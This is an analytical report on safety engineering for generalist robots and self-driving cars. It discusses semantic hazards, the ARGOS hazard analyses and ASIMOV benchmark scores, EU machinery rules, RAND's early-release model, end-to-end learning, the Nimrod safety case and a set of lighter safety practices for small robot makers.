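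Listing combinations of objects soon becomes impractical. If a home contains 200 kinds of object, substance and person, they form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. An engineer who spent one minute on each group of three would need almost eleven working years to cover that one home.

### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues divide the hazards of generalist robots into physical and semantic ones. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of dangerous states, such as a hand moving too fast near a face. Safety layers deal with these physical hazards.

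Semantic safety depends on what things are and what people will do with them. A robot asked to clean a kitchen might mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off a poisonous gas. The owner would never think to forbid this, because anyone who asks for a clean kitchen assumes it will be cleaned safely. Handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old is dangerous because the child will put it in their mouth and may choke. The robot could do either without exceeding any limit on speed or force.

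Engineers could in principle extend the set of dangerous states to include the age of the child and the contents of every bottle, but Sinha and colleagues consider such a set extremely difficult to define and a full list of rules infeasible. They see no sharp line between the two kinds of safety. Hazards become more semantic as they depend more on context and as the harm takes longer to appear. A collision hurts someone at once, while a peanut in a meal causes harm later, and only if the eater is allergic.

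An accident caused by a semantic hazard can still be an avoidable engineering failure. Cleaner bottles carry warnings about mixing bleach with other products, so any competent team designing a cleaning robot would list this hazard. The team could limit the robot to one cleaning product per job, which requires no understanding of chemistry. An accident involving a rare combination that no product label, accident record or expert mentions would instead show a limit of safety engineering.

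### Safety requirements for each instruction

ARGOS, the system built by Chen and colleagues, tries to do the hazard analysis separately for each instruction. Given "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it works in two stages:

1. It picks out the important elements, here the child and the delivery, and looks up their properties in a set of rules written by experts. Children move suddenly, and a delivery has to stay steady. A language model then works out how up to three such elements could combine to cause harm.
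2. It retrieves relevant parts of safety standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, along with the robot's own limits, such as how hard it can brake. From these it writes a requirement that engineers can test.

Using properties makes the number of combinations manageable. If 20 properties covered all 200 things in the invented home, there would be only 1,140 groups of three properties to consider.

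ARGOS found that an emergency stop could scald the child, because hard braking makes the soup slosh. It proposed limiting how hard the robot brakes when it carries something hot. This finding is useful because many safety layers respond to danger by braking as hard as possible. But the requirement also needs a speed limit. A robot moving at 1 metre per second stops in 17 centimetres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and in 50 centimetres if it brakes at 1. With the gentler braking, it could run into a child who steps out 30 centimetres ahead. To still stop within 17 centimetres, it would have to carry soup at less than about 0.6 metres per second.

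Chen and colleagues tested the first stage on 48 starting situations, which ARGOS expanded into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared it with the same language model working without help, and with a version told to reason through the physics step by step. Another AI model scored the results, and three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. For that sample, these are the average scores out of 10 for uncovering rare hazards:

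| Method | AI judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

The human reviewers and the AI judge both ranked ARGOS first, but the humans were less impressed. They marked down the step-by-step method for repeating itself (it mentioned the risk of slipping six times in one case), which the AI judge had overlooked. They scored ARGOS only 0.83 points higher than the plain model. Individual scores varied by more than two points around their averages, so if the sample was split evenly between the methods, that lead could be due to chance.

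Only an AI judge scored the requirements from the second stage. The full system averaged 7.97 and the plain model averaged 7.38. A version with the safety standards but without the list of properties averaged 7.28, so giving the model the text of the standards did not raise its score on its own.

All of these scores are for text, and no robot carried out the task, so the experiment cannot show whether the requirements would prevent injuries. ARGOS also depends on its experts' rules. If nobody has recorded that bleach reacts with ammonia, the system has to rely on the language model to supply that fact. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS as an assistant to human experts, which suits a manufacturer preparing a product for sale but works less well for a robot in a kitchen, because an owner who has just asked for soup will not wait for an engineer to review the requirements.

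### Written rules for behaviour

Another approach is to give the robot general rules and have a language model check each proposed action against them. Sermanet and colleagues (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They generated rules automatically from examples of dangerous situations and had a model revise them to add nuance. For instance, a rule against handing anyone a knife might need an exception for a cook who asks for one.

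To test the rules, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions based partly on images of real scenes and on hospital reports of injuries. With the best generated rules, the model's answers agreed with human judgements 84.3 percent of the time. That was better than with no rules or with rules written by people, but almost one answer in six was still wrong. The average also doesn't show how serious the wrong answers were. Refusing to hand over a spoon and agreeing to hand over the blueberry would each count as one mistake. Sinha and colleagues want safety scores that separate failures by severity.

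DeepMind has since added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic, which is closer to how its robots work. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, identifies impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Parada describes the test but gives no scores.

### Does recognising a danger lead to safe movement?

A robot can recognise a danger and still cause harm. Sinha and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. The robot may make a bad plan. It may make a good plan but carry out the movement badly, as when it decides to pick up a bag of crisps and crushes it. Or it may give a sensible explanation and then do something that contradicts it.

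In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a robot arm without a safety filter always hit an obstacle in plain view, which gives some reason for concern. Vision-language-action models build on networks that can usually name such an object in a picture, but whatever the models had learned about objects did not keep the arm away from it. Huang and colleagues did not ask the models about the danger in words, though, so the experiment does not directly compare what the models recognized with how they moved the arm.

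Text tests probably predict safety best when the right response is to do nothing. If the reasoning model decides not to give a child a blueberry, and the robot can't start moving without its approval, that decision is enough to prevent the harm. Text tests predict safety much less well when the robot also needs physical skill. Suppose the model correctly decides to move a glass bottle of ammonia from the floor to a high shelf. In July, DeepMind's humanoid failed in more than half of its attempts to pick things up from the floor, and a dropped bottle could be worse than one left alone. Text tests are probably weakest for dangers that appear during a movement. For example, if a child runs in while the robot is pouring boiling water, a slow reasoning model may recognise the danger only after the water has spilled.

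Feng and colleagues point out that a language model's filters for harmful text do not check whether an action is physically possible for the robot, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. They recommend checking each plan against physical limits as well as rules about meaning.

A direct test would give a robot the same situations twice, once as questions and once as tasks with dummies and harmless liquids, then count how often the robot both answered correctly and moved safely. Makers could use the question tests as evidence for a safety case only to the extent that the two results agreed.

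### From training data to hardware

Sinha and colleagues argue that makers have to consider safety at every stage of building a capable robot and cannot add it afterwards. Their paper is a research agenda and has no experiment showing that this approach would reduce accidents, but it identifies specific weaknesses in current practice.

| Stage | What they propose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Record failures and rare dangerous events as well as successes | Collecting them can put people and robots at risk |
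| Design | Give the robot a memory, so that it knows it loosened a lid earlier | Nobody knows the best way to store such experiences |
| Training | Search for weaknesses, then retrain | Retraining can erode general abilities |
| Uncertainty | Detect unfamiliar situations | "Unfamiliar" is hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet |
| Operation | Ask a person, or use an automatic monitor | Too many questions overwhelm people, and the monitor needs knowledge as broad as the robot's |
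| Hardware | Add touch and smell sensors, and use soft materials | Sensors add hazards to detect but no understanding of them |

The proposal on data addresses a serious gap. Developers mostly record experts doing a task successfully, so a model's training data may include no examples of what happens after a pan starts to tip. Simulated video could fill part of this gap, but the models that generate it also have difficulty predicting events missing from their own training data.

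Without solving the problem of open-ended instructions, makers can improve safety most through hardware design. A light arm with a soft covering and weak motors will do less damage whatever its owner asks for. But it can still pour bleach into ammonia, and without a sense of smell it would not notice the toxic gas.

People can also misuse a generalist robot deliberately, by ordering it to do harm or tricking it into doing so.

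### Rules for humanoids and for the European market

In 2026, ISO was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need constant control to stay upright, whether on legs or on wheels. It is meant to fill a gap in older standards, which could usually assume that cutting the power makes a robot safe. A balancing robot can fall when it loses power, and until ISO publishes the draft, humanoid makers have no international standard written for this hazard. Even then, the standard would not cover a humanoid in a home, and a rule about balance would not prevent a robot from mixing the wrong cleaning products.

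The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Three of its provisions matter particularly for learned controllers:

- An outside body must assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that perform safety functions. The maker cannot approve these alone.
- Control systems with such behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must not let a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
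- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

Whether a robot's network needs outside assessment depends on what the network does. If a general model chooses the robot's movements but a conventional scanner stops the robot when someone comes near, the model may not need this assessment. If the maker relies on the model to detect people and stop the robot, the model performs a safety function. Lawyers may also argue about whether a network that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving".

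The second provision is awkward for a robot sold on the promise that it will do anything, because its maker has to define the task and "whatever the owner asks" hardly limits it. "Household cleaning" might be an acceptable definition, but it would still include tasks that involve bleach.

### Narrow tasks or broad understanding?

One response is to confine generalist robots to approved tasks until engineers have better methods. A robot limited to sorting brackets has a short list of hazards, and its makers can put a fence around it. Its operational design domain could grow one task at a time, as evidence accumulates. The model may be capable of much more, so a simple program outside it would have to reject any unapproved task.

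The amount of testing required is a reason to use this approach. By the rule of three, a maker needs about three million runs without a dangerous failure to show that such failures occur in fewer than one run in a million. If a run takes five minutes, that is 250,000 hours, which 100 robots working around the clock could complete in about three and a half months. Testing 1,000 tasks separately to the same standard would take the same robots 285 years. Makers could shorten this with evidence that many tasks share the same hazards.

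The opposing argument is that broad understanding makes a robot safer. Parada calls DeepMind's July reasoning model its safest for robots so far, because it follows safety rules better, notices nearby people more reliably and can bring the robot to a safe stop. Factory scanners cannot recognize risks such as allergies. Restricting a robot's task also does little to limit what it encounters. A robot approved only for wiping kitchen tables will still encounter knives, medicines and infants, and it should handle them better if it understands what they are.

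Makers can reconcile these arguments by limiting what a robot may do without limiting what it understands. The general model could be allowed to refuse a task or ask for help, but not to cancel a stop triggered by a separate safety layer. Its mistakes would then mostly cause delays, except where stopping is dangerous, as with the soup. On present evidence, confinement is the better starting point for robots strong enough to injure people. The published tests of understanding mostly measure answers to questions, and the best result on a real production line comes from a robot doing one task with one kind of part.

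## What is the case against heavy engineering process?

Confining robots to approved tasks leaves people driving and lifting for themselves while engineers gather evidence, and some of those people get hurt. Critics of heavy safety process also argue that it suits learned systems badly, that it turns into paperwork and that small firms cannot afford it.

### Waiting costs lives

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The next year Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what it would cost to keep driverless cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

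| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Advantage over human drivers at release | 10% | about 90% |
| Advantage reaches about 90% | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves more lives in Kalra and Groves's analysis partly because they expect cars to improve faster when they drive more. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their full report's finding that, over the long term, a 10 percent threshold saved more lives than a 75 or 90 percent threshold in every combination of conditions they tried.

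The model does not forecast any of those conditions. As RAND explains, users supply the pace of adoption and improvement, and the model works out the deaths. In Medical Xpress (2017), an official of the state highway safety association called the analysis "deeply speculative". (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, though RAND says this had no influence on the report.)

A simplified version shows which assumptions matter. Suppose 37,000 people would otherwise die every year, and the cars' share of miles and their safety advantage both rise in straight lines. Late release then saves about 400,000 lives by 2070 and early release about 780,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allows for growing traffic, but the ratio is almost the same. Changing the early scenario gives these results:

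| Early release, with one change | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| No change | 780,000 |
| A backlash stops the cars at once, and they start again from scratch in 2035 | 390,000 |
| Adoption takes 80 years instead of 40 | 410,000 |
| The cars are really 20% more dangerous at release, but still reach 90% safer by 2035 | 770,000 |
| The cars are 10% safer and never improve | 90,000 |
| The cars are 20% more dangerous and never improve | 180,000 extra deaths |

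A backlash would therefore have to delay the cars by about 15 years to cancel the benefit of releasing them early. A false claim about their safety at release has little effect, because few of them are on the road in the first years. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether they keep improving. The model therefore supports early release by companies that reliably find their mistakes and check their repairs, which is a large part of what safety engineers do.

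The objection still has force, because in the simplified model, delaying the whole industry by a year leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070. But the safeguards missing from the accidents in this report would seldom have taken a year to put in place. Uber had used a second operator until a few months before the Tempe crash, and Cruise could have tested its cars with a dummy in an afternoon. Cruise also lost far more time from its failure than the test would have taken, since GM stopped funding its robotaxis 14 months after the dragging accident.

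Public trust also affects how many lives the cars can save. A survey cited in Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) found that 13 percent of American drivers would trust a self-driving car and 61 percent would be afraid to ride in one. Airlines once had a similar problem. In testimony published as MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson said that after the Second World War only 20 percent of Americans were willing to fly, because airliners crashed so often. Kalra has also warned that a backlash could halt the industry, and thinks the right safety threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

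A threshold of 10 percent would also be hard to enforce. Measuring a death rate to within 10 percent requires about 384 deaths, which would take nearly 190 years of driving at the current pace of Waymo's fleet. Injury crashes are common enough that their rate could be measured that precisely within months. Waymo's safety advantage is large enough to be clear already, but a company with a small advantage could not prove it before release.

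### Data instead of hand-built parts

In a conventional self-driving system, one module finds objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. Engineers decide what each module passes to the next. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla argues that nobody can define these interfaces well. Tesla instead trains one network to turn sensor data into driving controls, an approach called end-to-end learning. When the network drives badly in training, the correction adjusts all its parameters, including those that process the images, so it can learn which details matter for steering.

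Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives Elluswamy's example of a car deciding whether to go around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Writing a rule for this is hard, but people make such decisions all the time, and a network can learn from them. Tesla came to this view late. According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk was unconvinced when he first heard about end-to-end AI from Wayve, a British company, and Tesla chose separate modules.

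The Uber crash supports the critics on this point. A network trained end to end would not have contained the hand-written rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, though it might have had another weakness.

Developers also have results to show. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast from autumn 2025, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company took journalists for drives in Tokyo four months after it first drove there, using a car model that was also new to the company. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published in January 2026, describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions. A network with 10 million parameters handled its balance and coordination, replacing 109,504 lines of hand-written code. But The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip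 into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic.

The best argument for data is its quantity. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. An event that happens once in a million hours would appear in that data about four times a day, and no team of engineers could think of as many odd situations as the data would contain. If developers can also update every car within days, they can correct a fault long before a conventional maker has finished its documentation.

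But people drove or supervised most of those hours, so the recordings are better evidence of what happens on roads than of what the network would do alone. Someone also has to notice the four events, retrain the network and check that it has not become worse at something else. Waymo's school bus fault came from an update, and repairing it took eight weeks from the first known incident.

The developers don't rely on data alone. Kendall says that Wayve cannot simply add data and hope the errors disappear. He wants a design that is functionally safe and has "a robust behavioral safety case", and says Wayve puts each system through its own safety licensing before it goes on the road. But he rejects combining a learned driver with a rule-based one, which he says often gives "the worst of both worlds". Tesla's supervised system still depends on a human driver and a separate check on that driver's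 attention. Figure's announcement describes the learned controller as handling safe movement and mentions no separate safety layer, though the robot may have one.

The argument against heavy process is mostly about how to build the controller. A team can do hazard analysis, test whole encounters and add a separate stop circuit however the controller is built. Kendall fairly calls it naive to expect engineers to trace a complex machine's behaviour to a single line of code, but a factory can still test whether an arm stops before it reaches a person.

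End-to-end learning makes checking harder. Testers of a modular system can count how often the detector misses a pedestrian, as SMIRK's testers did, but with a single network they may be able to measure only the driving. Developers can train the network to also output the objects it detects, but the steering may not depend on that output. Elluswamy concedes that modular systems may be easier to debug at first, in a passage reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. The panel described by Li and colleagues expected end-to-end systems to need more testing after development because they are harder to interpret.

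### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had been in service for almost 37 years, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression.

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains what went wrong:

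- BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among them.
- BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.
- The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard as tolerable.
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

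Everyone involved tended to assume the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Few of the people who flew and maintained it knew the safety case existed.

The Nimrod safety case is probably the best evidence that heavy process can do harm, because it gave people confidence they should not have had. But it listed the fire hazard, and anyone who had read the list and insisted on closing the catastrophic entries could have started the repair, so the loss was an avoidable engineering failure. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented it. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained of documents padded for bulk but still called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended making them short, writing them in-house with the people who operate the machine, and renaming them "risk cases".

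Leveson's criticism would apply even to a competent safety case. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that one can always find a way to argue that something is safe, and that people who set out to prove it will notice the evidence in their favour, which is confirmation bias. For example, an engineer asked to show that a robotaxi stops for school buses will collect drives in which it stopped, whereas one asked how it could fail might park it where it blocks the bus, which is the test Waymo needed. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

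In the mailing-list discussion *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) prefers a required process because engineers who must follow set steps cannot choose which evidence to present. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied by citing a study in which confirmation bias did not affect people's ability to spot logical fallacies. This reply is weak because an argument can be free of fallacies and still leave out an awkward test. A better reply is that a required process can fail in the same way. Boeing and the FAA followed the rules for modified aircraft, and the 737 MAX still crashed.

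Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case rules for Britain's offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, gives the most practical answer in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why the British and Australian rules depend on a skilled regulator who challenges the case. The Nimrod's safety case had no such challenger, because its adviser had not read the reports.

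### Does process reduce accidents?

There seems to be no controlled trial of safety cases. Such a trial would be very hard to run, because a company would have to develop the same product twice, with and without a safety case, and then wait for rare accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for their value "poor" and say it consists mostly of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of single projects. All three work at the University of York, which has promoted safety cases for decades, and Hawkins led the AMLAS guidance, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, and they think the useful question is whether a safety case works better than a particular alternative.

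The field evidence is suggestive at best. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and said that North Sea data did not support it. He cited a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But the review collected opinions about benefits and did not show that the rules had reduced accidents.

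Leveson's own best example is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Until then the Navy had lost a submarine every two or three years. At that rate it would have lost 16 to 24 over the next 48 years, but Leveson says it lost none. That is true only of submarines certified under the programme. The Scorpion, which was not certified, sank in 1968. The drop is too large to be luck, but changes in submarines and training over those decades may also have contributed. Wilkinson objects that the Navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, while oil platforms differ widely and belong to many companies. By that reasoning, SUBSAFE is better evidence for using such a programme on a uniform robotaxi fleet than on household robots.

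There is also evidence that hazard analysis finds dangers, even if nobody can count the accidents it prevents. Leveson reports that one analysis of a new American missile defence system found so many ways the system could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. Leveson developed the method, so she has a stake in its success, but an outside customer found the results serious enough to stop work.

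### Small firms and old methods

An assessment costs almost as much for a few machines as for many. If one costs $500,000 (an invented figure), it adds $5 to the price of each robot when 100,000 are made, and $10,000 when 50 are made. Large companies can afford this, and may even welcome rules that keep out competitors. Small customers lose as well. The panel described by Li and colleagues thought flexible robots would be especially useful to small manufacturers, which could teach one robot to cover for several kinds of missing staff. The Vectra review also mentioned one or two cases where the offshore rules may have made it uneconomic to keep operating.

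Companies sometimes overestimate these costs. Children used to suffocate in discarded refrigerators because they could not open the latches from inside. American manufacturers said they could not afford safer latches, but after Congress required them in 1956, they switched to magnetic ones, which were cheaper and more reliable. Leveson chose this example to make a point, and many rules do cost money, but it shows why regulators should check a manufacturer's estimate before accepting it.

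Standards can also preserve methods that no longer fit, such as code coverage, which reveals little about a neural network. The standard speed limit for factory arms slowed work far more than newer filters did in simulations by Parma and colleagues, although the filter they tried on a real arm did not always keep it at a safe distance. Li and colleagues' panel criticised rigid traffic rules because a car may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. The panel wants companies to publish how their cars rank safety against other rules. Publishing this would be useful for a company like Waymo, given the cause of its school bus fault.

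Wilkinson says that detailed rules could never have kept up with offshore technology and would have stifled new safety measures. Britain chose safety cases largely for that reason, so the usual remedy for outdated rules is the flexible argument that Leveson distrusts. Safety cases may not help small firms either, because buying a certified scanner and putting up a fence of a specified height is much easier than writing an argument and finding someone qualified to judge it. A sensible standard could offer fixed requirements for ordinary machines and the option of a safety case for makers who want to do something new.

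### What a lighter discipline would keep

These critics object to particular documents, rules and thresholds, but none wants to abandon discipline. Kendall wants a safety case, and Haddon-Cave wants safety cases to be shorter. Leveson distrusts safety cases, but lists poor hazard analysis, neglected change control and bad reporting among the common factors in major accidents. Only the argument about delay could justify skipping the safety work, and only if that work took far longer than most of the missing safeguards would have taken.

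A small robot maker could keep four practices without much paperwork:

| Practice | Light version | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A short list of serious hazards, written with the people who will work beside the robot, and a named person responsible for each | The Nimrod's fire hazard stayed open |
| Independent review | One competent outsider who reads everything and can delay the release | QinetiQ approved reports it had not read |
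| Change control | A page for each release saying what changed, which safeguards it could affect and which tests the team repeated | Boeing had no safety analysis for the MCAS it put into service |
| Incident reporting | A record of injuries and near misses, shared with customers and regulators | The Tyler clinic did not learn of the earlier Therac-25 accident |

The light versions leave out things like long descriptions of trivial hazards, documents by consultants who have never seen the machine, and a new safety case for every minor update. They still require someone with the authority to say no. A ten-person company could probably complete a light version in a few weeks for a robot arm behind a fence. It would need far more evidence for a humanoid working among small children, even if it kept the documents short.
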